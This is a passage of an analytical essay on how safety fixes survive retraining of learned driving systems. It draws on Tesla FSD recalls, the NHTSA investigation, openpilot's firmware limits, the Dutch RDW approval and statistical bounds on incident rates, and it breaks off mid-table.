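- **Turn lanes.** Cars sometimes left a turn-only lane to continue straight ahead. They could still do so, but the software now treated the manoeuvre as a lane change and used the turn signal.

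The yellow-light logic shows how engineers can test such a fix. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 40 metres before the line, and the light will turn red in 3 seconds. Stopping requires firm but not violent braking, at 15²/(2 × 40), or 2.8 metres per second squared. If the car drives on, it will be 5 metres past the line when the light turns red. At 70 metres from the line the choice is easy, because gentle braking at 1.6 metres per second squared is enough and the car would otherwise enter the intersection well after the light turned red. An engineer can write down the right answer for a few hundred such cases, run the cases through the function, and repeat the test on every later release.

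According to a footnote in the release notes, the remedy "will carry over to all subsequent software releases" containing FSD Beta, which was an ordinary promise for the hand-written system. Hetzner (2023) reported in *The tech CEO behind the Super Bowl ad warning against self-driving tech* that NHTSA considered only some of its concerns resolved and kept a wider investigation open.

### Version 12 and the stop sign

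Musk demonstrated version 12 in August 2023, six months after the second recall, by livestreaming a drive through Palo Alto in a Model S. Kothari (2023) reported in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* that Musk said version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had "basically none of that". Version 12 had no code written to make the car slow for speed bumps, leave room for cyclists or stop at stop signs, and had instead learned from videos of people driving.

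At one intersection the car slowed for a stop sign but did not stop, and drove over the painted stop marking. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software team, said Tesla's analysis of its data had found that only 0.5 per cent of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Later in the drive the car nearly ran a red light, and Musk intervened.

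The car at the stop sign behaved much as the recalled function had, although there is no published figure for its speed and the intersection may not have been an all-way stop. The car was running a development version, five months before the first customers received version 12, so the incident does not show that Tesla broke its promise. But it does show that the fix to the old code did not automatically apply to the network, which Tesla had to train to behave as the recall had already required.

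According to the customer release notes quoted by Teslarati, a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips replaced the code for driving on city streets. "End-to-end" means that one network handles everything from camera images to driving decisions. Version 12 was still called FSD Beta, so the 2023 footnote covered it.

### How a fix persists in code and in a network

The engineers who disabled the rolling stop could find the code that permitted it. They could then add a test in which a car approaches an empty all-way stop and has to stop completely. Programmers sometimes undo a fix by accident, for example by merging an old copy of a file into a new release. The test then fails, and comparing the two releases shows which lines came back.

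In a network trained on human driving, the fix depends on which examples the developers select. If Tesla had a million clips of people at stop signs, Elluswamy's figure implies that about 5,000 would show a full stop, so a network that copied the typical driver would rarely come to a full stop. To make full stops half of the examples, Tesla could discard 990,000 of the other 995,000 clips or count each full stop 199 times. To make them 99 per cent of the examples, it would have to count each one about 19,700 times.

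The training objective can also cause rolling stops. Suppose it penalises the squared error in speed, and in situations that the network cannot tell apart, half of the drivers stop at the line and half cross it at 4 mph. The network then minimises its average error by crossing at 2 mph, which is still a rolling stop. Other objectives avoid this averaging, and Tesla has not published the one it uses.

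Many of the 0.5 per cent who stopped probably did so because another car was coming. A network trained on those clips could learn to stop fully for traffic and keep rolling when the intersection is empty, which is close to the case that NHTSA singled out in 2023. To prevent this, the developers need enough clips of full stops at empty intersections, which are presumably the rarest kind.

Later work on a different behaviour can undo the selection. If the team adds a million unfiltered clips to improve how the car handles roundabouts, some will contain stop signs, and the share of rolling stops in the training data will rise again. The result may be a negative flip, a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong, even though nobody changed the original stop-sign clips.

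Tesla therefore has to measure the behaviour again after every training run. By the 3/n rule, if a new version came to a full stop at about 3,000 stop signs in a row, Tesla could claim with 95 per cent confidence that it rolls through fewer than 1 in 1,000. That claim would hold only for the mix of roads, weather and light in the test. To make the same claim separately for each of ten kinds of conditions, Tesla would need about 30,000 stops.

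A company with millions of cars and a simulator can feasibly test whether a new model halts the car, and a computer can easily check whether the car's speed reached zero. Stored video is of limited use for these tests because it shows only what the cameras saw while the car followed its original path. If the new model brakes earlier, the next recorded image no longer matches what its cameras would see. Whether the car halts is a closed-loop property, so the tests need a real car or a simulator that generates new images.

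The speed setting that Tesla removed as part of the 2023 remedy was in the menu, outside the network, so it will stay removed unless somebody restores it. The remedy's yellow-light logic is harder to preserve because it was part of the code that the network replaced.

### Investigation PE25012

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates the number of cars at 2,882,566. The agency started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes in which 23 people were injured and nobody died.

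The two most common violations were driving through red lights and entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Six of the red-light cases ended in a crash in the intersection, and four of those crashes injured someone. Several red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action at that intersection, but did not describe the action. Fixing the problem there would be weak evidence that the cars handle similar intersections correctly.

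By 3 December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The letter also asks about violations at railway crossings. Some of the reports resemble the behaviour that Tesla fixed in 2023:

| Situation in the 2023 recall | Closest matter in PE25012 | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Driving through late in the yellow phase | Driving through red lights | Related, but a different violation |
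| Too short a halt at stop signs | Failing to stop fully at intersections with traffic lights | Similar manoeuvre, different signal |
| Slow adjustment to speed limits | None among the main types | No match |
| Leaving a turn-only lane to go straight | Driving straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane | Closest match |

Even the closest match between the 2023 and 2025 problems is inexact. In 2023 the concern was cars leaving the turn lane, and the remedy made them signal. In 2025 cars stayed in the turn lane and went straight, or turned from a through lane. NHTSA had 4 crash reports, 6 complaints and 1 media report of the two 2025 errors combined.

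Later reports concern other rules FSD has to follow, but most are single cases. In August 2026 a car running version 14.3.7, the newest release, kept moving towards the tracks at a railway crossing with flashing lights as a train approached, and a motoring journalist had to brake. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, counted this as at least the third such case Electrek had documented that year. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, describes a crash in New Jersey in July 2025. Tesla confirmed to NHTSA that driver assistance was on, but the public record does not show whether it was FSD or the older Autopilot, which is different software.

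Speed limits came up again in autumn 2026, when a petitioner alleged that Tesla's driverless taxis speed through active school zones. NHTSA is deciding whether to investigate. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the agency's file has four incidents and no crashes. Because the taxis have no human driver, their behaviour is only indirect evidence about the software in customers' cars.

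Public documents do not show whether the 2022 and 2023 remedies were lost when the network replaced the code. To find out, someone would have to run the same tests on a late release of version 11 and an early release of version 12, and nobody has published such a comparison. The incident counts cannot settle the question, because the 2025 investigation covers about eight times as many cars as the 2023 recall and NHTSA's opening document does not give the software version in each incident. The known incidents are compatible with lost fixes, fixes that never fully worked, and new errors unrelated to the recalls.

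### What NHTSA asked for

In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the missing evidence. Request 9 covers every modification since the start of production that may relate to the violations. For each one, Tesla must give the reason, the old and new version numbers, and its own assessment of the effect on safety, with supporting evidence and any expected or actual reduction in violations. If Tesla does not intend to file a recall for the modification, it must explain why. The request also covers changes planned for the next 120 days.

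This is close to asking for Tesla's change-impact analyses. A good answer on version 12 would list the tests Tesla repeated when it removed the old code and show whether they covered the recalled behaviours. The agency also requested the monthly distance driven with FSD engaged and the software version in each incident. It could use these figures to calculate violations per mile and look for a jump after a particular release.

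In Request 5, NHTSA asks how the system classified the traffic light in each crash and what it planned to do. This may be harder to answer for a network than for the old software. In version 11, engineers could check whether the perception software had reported a red light and how the driving code had used that report. An end-to-end network can drive on without ever separately classifying the light as red or not. The car's screen shows traffic lights, so some part of the software classifies them, but the driving decision does not have to depend on that classification.

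At least some of the cars in the red-light incidents stopped completely before driving on. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese overview of the disputes about FSD, treats this as a sign that the cars detected the light but chose the wrong action. NHTSA's opening document does not draw that conclusion, and the network might equally have misread the light a few seconds after the car stopped.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline several times. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records that in mid-January Tesla still had 8,313 possible incident records to review by hand, at about 300 a day. In March the agency moved the deadline for request 9 to 13 April. Its memo on that extension notes an agreement to limit Tesla's answer to "FSD (Supervised)", the name Tesla adopted in 2024 after the first releases of version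 12. If Tesla applied that limit strictly, its answer leaves out the 2023 remedy and the original change from code to network. The last known extension, for the crash narratives, ran to 17 April.

Tesla's answer to request 9 does not appear to be public, and it may never be, because Tesla can request confidential treatment. In the separate investigation of crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) explains that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response, so no public version exists. In the latest available status report, from 2 September 2026, Sina described PE25012 as still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, with no recall.

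Tesla can also point to its operating history. Sina cites company figures of more than 10 billion miles driven with FSD by May 2026 and one major collision per 5.3 million miles. Critics object that many of those miles are on easy motorways. The total also combines hand-written and learned versions, which makes it less useful for judging whether fixes were lost. A low collision rate is weak evidence about rolling stops, since most of them end without a collision.

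### openpilot: a learned driver behind hand-written limits

The company comma.ai has also moved driving decisions into a network, but it kept a small hand-written program between the network and the car. Its open-source software, openpilot, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It runs on a device that owners install in cars made by other companies. Earlier versions used a network to interpret the road and a conventional optimisation program to plan the path. Over several releases, up to version 0.10 in August 2025, comma.ai moved much of the planning into the network.

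The network can command the car only through a separate microcontroller called the panda, whose firmware is written in C and contains no learned parts. The firmware checks each message against fixed limits and blocks any that exceed them. It also stops accepting commands when the driver presses the brake pedal or the cancel button.

The limits depend on the car. In the code published in 2025, typical limits are 2 metres per second squared for acceleration and 3.5 for braking. For cars that accept a steering angle, the firmware limits sideways acceleration to about 3 metres per second squared and its rate of change to about 5 metres per second cubed. Many other cars accept a steering torque instead. On Toyotas, the requested torque can rise by at most 15 units per message, up to a maximum of 1,500, so at 100 messages a second it takes at least a second to go from zero to the maximum.

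These limits support a claim that the car cannot change its path too quickly for the driver to react. Suppose the network suddenly steers as hard as the firmware allows. Sideways acceleration reaches its limit after 0.6 seconds, when the car has moved 0.18 metres to the side. After one second it has moved about 0.8 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide has 0.9 metres on each side, so it starts to leave the lane after slightly more than a second.

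The calculation doesn't depend on the network, so it holds for any set of weights. After retraining, comma.ai can keep the firmware's review, unit tests and structural coverage. The calculation assumes that a driver will react within a second, much as Boeing assumed a reaction within 4 seconds for MCAS. A new model can weaken that assumption while staying well within the limits, if it drives so smoothly that drivers pay less attention.

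The firmware also can't check whether a manoeuvre is appropriate, because it has no access to camera images and so can't detect a traffic light or a pedestrian. A car that drives through a red light at a steady 15 metres per second requests no acceleration, no braking and hardly any steering, so all of its messages are within the limits. A rolling stop, a gentle drift into the oncoming lane, or a failure to brake for a pedestrian would also be within the limits. Nearly all the violations in PE25012 could probably have happened with limits like these in place.

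A limit can also prevent the right action. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 57 metres to stop, compared with 25 metres for the hypothetical emergency brake at the start. If the car has to stop in a shorter distance, the driver has to brake harder, or the car's own emergency braking has to do so if it is still active.

### Checkers that know more about the road

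A hand-written checker can cover more hazards if it receives information about the surroundings. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, published a set of such rules in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of them gives the minimum distance to the car ahead:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

Here v is the speed of the following car and w the speed of the car ahead. The rule assumes that the following car accelerates at rate a during a reaction time ρ and then brakes at rate b or harder, while the car ahead brakes no harder than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. With both cars at 20 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, and values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B, the distance is about 40 metres. If the gap becomes smaller than that, the checker makes the car brake, regardless of the planner's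 output.

As with the proof for the emergency brake, the rule guarantees that the following car will not hit the one ahead, as long as its assumptions hold. Retraining the network that plans the route through traffic doesn't affect that guarantee, but retraining the network that measures distances does, because the checker uses its output. If that network fails to detect the car ahead, the checker calculates nothing and approves the plan.

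A hand-written rule about stop signs or red lights would have the same dependence. A carmaker could require the car to reach zero speed before every stop sign on a map, which would preserve the 2022 fix in a form that engineers can locate and test. The rule would then depend on the map's accuracy and would miss newly installed signs. A map can give a traffic light's position but not its colour, so the checker would also need a camera and a classifier, and the classifier would need its own safety evidence after each retraining.

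Some carmakers go further and run a complete conventional driving system beside the learned one as a safeguard. The Mercedes-Benz CLA does this with software from the chip company Nvidia, and an end-to-end network does most of the driving. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in January 2026 that a separate evaluator checks whether the network can be trusted in the current situation and, if not, hands control to the conventional system. The safety nets for ACAS Xu also fall back on older logic, but their developers could work out in advance every case in which the network was wrong, whereas the CLA's evaluator has to assess each situation as the car drives.

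Much of the safety argument therefore depends on the evaluator. It must switch to the conventional system often enough to prevent the network's errors, but not so often that the car drives like the older product the network was meant to improve on. The two systems may also share cameras or perception networks, so they are not necessarily independent. A fix in the conventional code, such as requiring a full stop at every stop sign, remains in place each time the network is retrained, but it protects people only when the evaluator gives that code control.

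## Approving a learned driving system that keeps being updated

US regulators began investigating FSD after Tesla had released it to customers, but in the European Union a carmaker needs a government authority's approval before release. On 10 April 2026 RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, became the first in the EU to approve FSD (Supervised), after examining it for more than 18 months. According to Readit's *The Netherlands Becomes First European Country to Approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026), the approval covered software version 2026.3.6. Tesla keeps changing that software, so somebody has to decide how much of the evidence still applies to each new version.

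### Type approval and the exemption for new technology

Type approval is a government authority's approval of a vehicle or component design before anyone may sell or use it. The manufacturer then has to build every unit to that design. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year, and it assesses a driver assistance system as a component. An approval from one EU country is normally valid in all the others.

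FSD falls under UN Regulation 171, which sets requirements for systems that steer, accelerate and brake while the driver supervises. The regulation limits which manoeuvres a system may start by itself and how hard the car may corner. It also sets when the system must ask drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. FSD does not stay within all of these limits, so RDW approved it under Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's type-approval law. Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, was also approved under Article 39.

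Article 39 lets an authority approve a new technology that conflicts with existing requirements. The manufacturer must explain the conflict and provide test results showing that the technology is at least as safe and clean as the requirements demand. Until the European Commission authorises the exemption, the approval is provisional and valid only in the country that issued it, though other EU countries can choose to recognise it. *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), points out that if the Commission authorises the exemption, Article 40 obliges it to start adapting the rules. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), expects the adaptation to take about two years, after which any manufacturer can use the technology.

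Under Regulation 171, a manufacturer can argue that a car is safe by showing that it respects each limit, and a test engineer can check the limits one at a time. Article 39 instead requires the manufacturer to compare two levels of safety. For a system that drives on any road in any traffic, that comparison depends largely on statistics.

### Tesla's five exemptions

Tesla's *Article 39*, an online collection of evidence for the application, gives three reasons for the conflict with Regulation 171. One is that FSD's neural network learned to drive by imitating people and chooses its path by a probabilistic optimisation, which Tesla calls incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". The others are that the regulation restricts what the system may do and the conditions in which it may do it. Tesla asked for permission to do five things:

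1. On highways, start manoeuvres without the driver's command and leave out the requests to hold the wheel, as long as a camera can monitor the driver.
2. Do the same on other roads.
3. Start a manoeuvre even if the system has detected that the driver is distracted or has just issued a warning.
4. Exceed the limit on sideways acceleration.
5. In certain cases, drive faster than the detected speed limit to match the surrounding traffic.

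The argument about determinism is weaker than it sounds. A network with fixed parameters gives the same answer to the same input, and a tester can measure how hard a car corners without knowing how it chose its path. Sideways acceleration is also one of the easiest things to limit in a learned system, and openpilot's firmware does so. A hand-written system that drove hands-off through towns would probably need most of the same exemptions. Traficom makes a more convincing point, that current rules assume separate systems or functions working side by side, whereas an end-to-end system operates as one, and that the Dutch approval contains some individual exemptions for this reason.

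The exemptions also make later versions harder to check. Engineers can quickly test a retrained network against a fixed limit, but they need new statistics if a statistical comparison has replaced that limit.

### The statistics offered instead

Tesla's main results compare FSD with people driving Teslas that have active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, but without FSD.

| Evidence | Result |
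|---|---|
| Collisions in North America | 40 to 69% fewer major collisions and 48 to 59% fewer minor ones, depending on the type of road |
| Automatic emergency braking in North America | 74 to 84% fewer activations |
| Test cars in eight European countries | No collision due to FSD's performance in 793,000 miles (1.28 million km) |
| Fixed routes in six European cities | No safety-critical event in over 230,000 scenario tests, and a pass rate above 99% |
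| 708 European samples of driving above the detected limit | In 98% of the high-speed cases, no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic |

The European figures come from the relevant roads, but they cover short distances. By the 3/n rule, 1.28 million kilometres without a collision support a claim that the collision rate is below about one per 425,000 kilometres. Tesla's own engineering drivers were supervising the system during that driving. The system passed 98.9 per cent of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77, none of which was safety-critical by Tesla's definition.

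The North American figures cover nearly 2 billion miles in 2025, so chance is a minor problem. The larger problem is that drivers decide when to use FSD. Tesla separates the results by road type but concedes that it cannot control for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, or how complex the situations were. It therefore calls the results "observational associations", not estimates of FSD's effect.

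An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose that on one type of road, cars have 1 collision per million kilometres in easy conditions and 4 in hard ones, whether FSD or a person is driving. Easy conditions make up 90 per cent of the distance driven with FSD, because drivers switch it off when the traffic gets difficult, but only half of the distance driven without it. FSD then has 1.3 collisions per million kilometres and manual driving has 2.5, so FSD appears to prevent 48 per cent of collisions although it prevents none. Tesla's figures may still reflect a real benefit, but this kind of selection could produce a reduction of 40 to 69 per cent on its own.

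Some of the evidence also concerns different software. For the third exemption, Tesla reports that only 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds after an attention warning to the driver. It notes that these cars used the North American driver monitoring system. RDW insists that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. If RDW is right, American data is weaker evidence about the European version, whether the data is crashes that count against it or kilometres that count in its favour.

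### RDW's tests and the safety council's questions

According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June 2026, RDW compared test cars using FSD in Europe with recent Teslas that did not have it. It checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own experts reviewed the statistics. RDW also carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. The assessment included data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with FSD in Europe. Even with no collisions over that distance, the data would only support a collision rate below one per 600,000 kilometres, so the safety argument had to depend heavily on the test runs and the checks on driver monitoring.

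The day before the explanation appeared, the Dutch infrastructure minister had to defend the approval in parliament. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) had reported, citing Reuters, that Tesla gave RDW its self-published safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading marketing. According to Nieuws.nl's *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen* (2026), the minister said that people could doubt Tesla's claim, but that it had played no part in RDW's assessment. Both accounts can be true if Tesla submitted the statistics and RDW did not use them.

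In April RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it said only "at least as safe", which is all Article 39 requires. Both times it cited the continuous, strict monitoring of the driver as the reason. Traficom likewise describes the driver's attention and intervention as the system's primary means of managing risk. The case for approval therefore depends on the driver as well as the network.

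Six days after the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions in a letter, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). RDW's two public explanations, the first of which came before the letter, contain answers to some of them.

| ETSC's question | RDW's public explanations |
|---|---|
| Can RDW publish evidence that FSD makes roads safer? | They describe the tests but give no results, citing commercially sensitive information |
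| How well does driver monitoring work, for example if the driver is holding a phone? | Sensors check the driver's eyes and whether the hands are available; no accuracy figures |
| Did anyone test FSD in other EU countries? | Data came from driving in Europe; no breakdown by country |
| How does RDW monitor FSD on the road? | Continuous analysis of data, with mandatory reports from Tesla every month instead of every year |
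| How did RDW deal with the US investigations into glare and red lights? | The US and European versions are not comparable |
| Did RDW test FSD at night? | Not mentioned |
| How did it assess drivers who come to rely on FSD over weeks or months? | Not mentioned |

Saying that the software is different does not fully answer the question about the US investigations, because two versions can differ and still share a fault, especially if both depend on the same kind of cameras. Results from European tests in low sun and fog would be more informative. RDW may well have such results, since it tested in extreme weather, but it has not published them.

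### The EU-wide decision

In early December 2026, the EU had not yet decided whether to authorise FSD in all member states. Member states vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, which discussed FSD in May and June without voting. Traficom then expected a vote in October. According to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the agenda for 15 December lists a possible vote for the first time. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) of 1 December also describes a vote that day only as possible. Authorisation needs votes in favour from at least 15 countries with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals lapse after six months.

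TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reports that the Netherlands and 11 other EU countries have approved the system for their own roads. ETSC objects to the approval procedure as well as the system. electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (2026) quotes ETSC's complaint that the committee meets behind closed doors and could open European urban and rural roads to hands-free driving "on the back of a single national approval".

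### The changes RDW approved in November

The negotiations before the vote produced the first public examples of how RDW handles a change. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW announced on 3 November that it had approved several changes at Tesla's request. 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the changes. Drivers had been able to let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent. The new maximum is 10 per cent, and the setting returns to zero each time the car starts. The system's name also changed to "Tesla Assisted Driving". Germany had made the lower speed margin and a new name its conditions for voting in favour.

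RDW concluded that the changes would not harm how the system works or how the car drives, and would have no unexpected effects. The conditions of the original approval still applied, so RDW did not amend it. RDW published the reason for this no-impact decision.

The reason is sound for most hazards. Every speed a driver can select after the change was also available before it, so evidence that covered a margin of 50 per cent also covers 10. As with the extra metre of margin in the emergency brake, engineers can work out the effect of the edit exactly. But the lower margin can cause a problem when the system misreads a speed limit and drives too slowly. According to Traficom, this sometimes happens and was the justification for the large margin. If the car mistakes a 100 km/h road for a 50 km/h road, the driver can now set it only to 55 km/h, whereas before the change they could set it to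 75. A complete impact analysis therefore has to consider traffic behind the car as well as obstacles ahead.

RDW approved a second set of changes on 16 November. *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that drivers must now hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and Jakobi adds that attention warnings come earlier. *特斯拉欧版FSD超130要握盘，是为欧盟投票铺路吗？* (马力工坊, 2026) reports that RDW checked these changes on a test track and public roads and found no negative effects. That article is machine-generated from public information, so it is weak evidence of how much RDW retested. Some retesting would make sense, because a change in what drivers have to do requires new evidence about drivers.

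As publicly described, both sets of changes concern settings, warnings and the name. A retrained driving network is harder to assess, and RDW does not say in its explanations how it would do so.

### Regulation 156 and the manufacturer's first judgement

UN Regulation 156 sets the general procedure for software updates in cars. An authority first audits the manufacturer's process for managing updates and issues a certificate that is valid for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer then has to:

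1. identify the cars that will receive it and check that it is compatible with their hardware and other software;
2. find out which approved systems it affects, directly or through another system;
3. determine whether it changes any value or function on which an approval depends, or adds a function that was absent when the authority approved the car;
4. determine whether it affects anything else that the car needs to operate safely;
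5. record the answers and, if the update may affect an approval, take it to the authority.

The authority can then decide that the existing approval still covers the car, extend the approval after further tests, or require a new one. Traficom relies on this procedure for older cars. It decided that a Tesla already on the road needs no separate inspection when it receives FSD, because the approval authority has assessed the car with the system installed.

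Approved software also has an identification number, which corresponds to a register of file versions and checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it will almost certainly change if any parameter changes. The register therefore serves much of the same purpose as Jaradat and Graydon's manifests. But the manufacturer has to change the identification number only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with the same number can be running different networks.

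The third task is the difficult one for a retrained network. The car still changes lanes and stops at red lights, so the list of functions is the same, and so are the stated limits. But the car may behave differently at a particular junction, and nothing in the approval documents would show it. Regulation 156 does not prescribe how many tests a manufacturer must run to find such differences. If Tesla repeated 1,000 approval runs and the new network passed them all, Tesla could claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 3 in 1,000 runs of that kind would fail. Those tests would detect a network that had become much worse, but not one that had developed a rare and dangerous fault.

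The procedure also leaves the initial judgement to the company that wants to release the update. Boeing likewise made the initial judgement about MCAS, and the FAA could not question an assessment it had not received. An authority can audit the manufacturer's records, but the update may already be in use by then.

### Other ways to regulate updates

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. Tesla can therefore release software in the United States without prior approval, as Electrek notes. This lets it correct a dangerous fault within days, whereas an approval procedure can delay both fixes and faulty updates. However, NHTSA has to reconstruct the history of the software later. Its investigation of traffic violations covers "all versions" of FSD, which avoids arguments about names and releases but combines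 the records of very different programs.

In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to file over-the-air updates with the ministry before releasing them. If an update alters a car's main technical parameters, the manufacturer must first get the product's approval changed, and if it corrects a safety defect, the manufacturer must treat it as a recall. Since January 2026, newly approved models have also had to meet a national standard for software updates, GB 44496, which covers mostly the same topics as Regulation 156. Filing makes it harder to change a model unnoticed, but it does not solve the problem of the third task, because retraining a network can leave all the main technical parameters unchanged.

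For changes of this kind, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device, under a change in the law made in December 2022. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the data, tests and acceptance limits it will apply to each one, and the risks those changes could introduce. For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain a model for reading X-rays on images from additional hospitals, and to release the new version only if it misses no more fractures than the old one on a reserved set of images. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application, but a change outside the plan still needs one. A similar plan for a driving network would be harder to write, because stored images cannot test a closed-loop property.

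### What 24 million kilometres can show

RDW also has a growing operating history. By mid-June 2026 nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". The 3/n rule turns such a record into a limit on the incident rate, and a short calculation shows where the rule comes from. Suppose that incidents happen independently at a constant average rate of r per kilometre. The probability of none in n kilometres is

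Pr(no incidents) = e^(−rn).

The 95 per cent upper bound on the incident rate r is the rate at which the probability of no incidents in n kilometres, e^(−rn), is 5 per cent. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. For 24 million kilometres without an incident, the bound is about one incident per 8 million kilometres.

RDW's explanation does not define a relevant incident. EVwire reports that Tesla counted three collisions in 7 million kilometres of non-highway driving in the Netherlands. If every collision counts, the 3/n rule, which assumes no incidents, does not apply. The calculation for three events gives an upper bound of 7.75/n, or about one collision per 900,000 kilometres. In late November an RDW manager said that the authority had not needed to intervene in any relevant incident since April. TecStudio points out that this does not mean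 no incident had occurred.

The record is also much too short to support any conclusion about deaths. Human drivers in a rich European country plausibly cause on the order of one fatal crash per 200 million kilometres. To show that FSD causes fewer, a regulator would need 600 million kilometres without a fatal crash, or 25 times the Dutch record. At their April-to-June rate, the 40,000 cars would take about four and a half years to drive that far, and Tesla will have replaced the network many times by then.

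### Counting old kilometres for a new version

Restarting the kilometre count from zero after every update is cautious, but it ignores relevant evidence if the new version closely resembles the old one. Counting all the old kilometres assumes what the manufacturer has to show, that the new version is no worse. Between these two extremes, there is a way to calculate how much of the old distance to count.

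Suppose the old version has an incident rate of r₁ and has driven n₁ kilometres, the new version has a rate of r₂ and has driven n₂, and neither has had an incident. Suppose also that the manufacturer can show that the new version is at most k times as dangerous as the old one, so that r₂ ≤ k·r₁. Then r₁ is at least r₂/k, and the probability of two clean records is at most e^(−r₂(n₂ + n₁/k)). The upper bound for the new version is therefore

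r₂ ≤ 3 / (n₂ + n₁/k).

Each old kilometre counts as 1/k of a new one. The next table applies this to 24 million old kilometres and 2 million new ones.

| What the manufacturer can show about the new version | Kilometres that count | Upper bound on incidents |
|---|---|---|
| No more dangerous than the old one (k = 1) | 26 million | One per 8.7 million km |
| At most twice as dangerous (k = 2) | 14 million | One per 4.7 million km |
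| At most ten times as dangerous (k = 10) | 4.4 million | One per 1.5 million km |
| Nothing | 2 million | One per 670,000 km |

The manufacturer can argue from the design that k is close to 1 for the lower speed margin, at least for collisions caused by speeding. For a retrained network it has to measure k, and incidents are too rare to use for this. To compare two rates of about one incident per 8 million kilometres, both versions would have to drive far enough to have several incidents. By then the manufacturer would not need the old version's record to support the new one.

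Near misses are more common than collisions, so a manufacturer could compare those instead, but they are an imperfect substitute. In Tesla's North American data, FSD reduced activations of automatic emergency braking by 74 to 84 per cent but major collisions by only 40 to 69 per cent. Estimating the reduction in collisions from the braking data would have overstated it, and the same could happen when comparing two versions of FSD.

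A manufacturer can also run the new network in customers' cars without connecting it to the controls, and record where its decisions differ from those of the version that is driving. If the two differ in an important way once every 10,000 kilometres, 24 million kilometres yield 2,400 cases. As with stored video, engineers have to simulate what would have happened next. If none of the 2,400 simulations ends in an incident, then by the 3/n rule the new decisions add at most one incident per 8 million kilometres to the old version's rate. The old version's rate is itself at most one per 8 million, so the total is at most one per 4 million, with at least 90 per cent confidence because both bounds have to hold. This estimate depends on a simulator that represents other road users well and a reliable way to recognise important differences.

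Even a good comparison of two networks leaves out the driver. The Dutch record includes every case where a driver corrected the car in time, so it measures FSD and its drivers together. Traficom was concerned that drivers with their hands off the wheel have to grab it while it may be turning. A new version could make fewer mistakes but make them more abruptly, or, like a smoother openpilot model, leave drivers less attentive. Before the old version's kilometres could count as evidence for the new one, Tesla would also have to show that drivers can correct the new version's mistakes just as reliably.

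## Emergency braking by camera: tracing a retrained model through its safety case

Retraining a network affects more of a safety case than the count of failure-free kilometres, so someone has to work out which other evidence needs redoing. Several research groups have tried to speed this up, mostly using emergency braking or pedestrian detection as their example.

### Tags, formulas and queries for a factory vehicle

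*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng et al., 2022) uses the example of a driverless factory vehicle with a camera-based emergency brake. Engineers tag the parts of the safety argument by subject, such as lighting or frame rate. They also express each piece of evidence as a measured quantity or a logical formula, so that a program can check whether it still holds. When something changes, a query over the argument finds the evidence that is no longer valid.

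In a small invented safety case, a vehicle travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop. Its camera takes 10 images per second, and the vehicle brakes when the network reports an obstacle in three consecutive images.

| Evidence | What a program or engineer checks | Tags |
|---|---|---|
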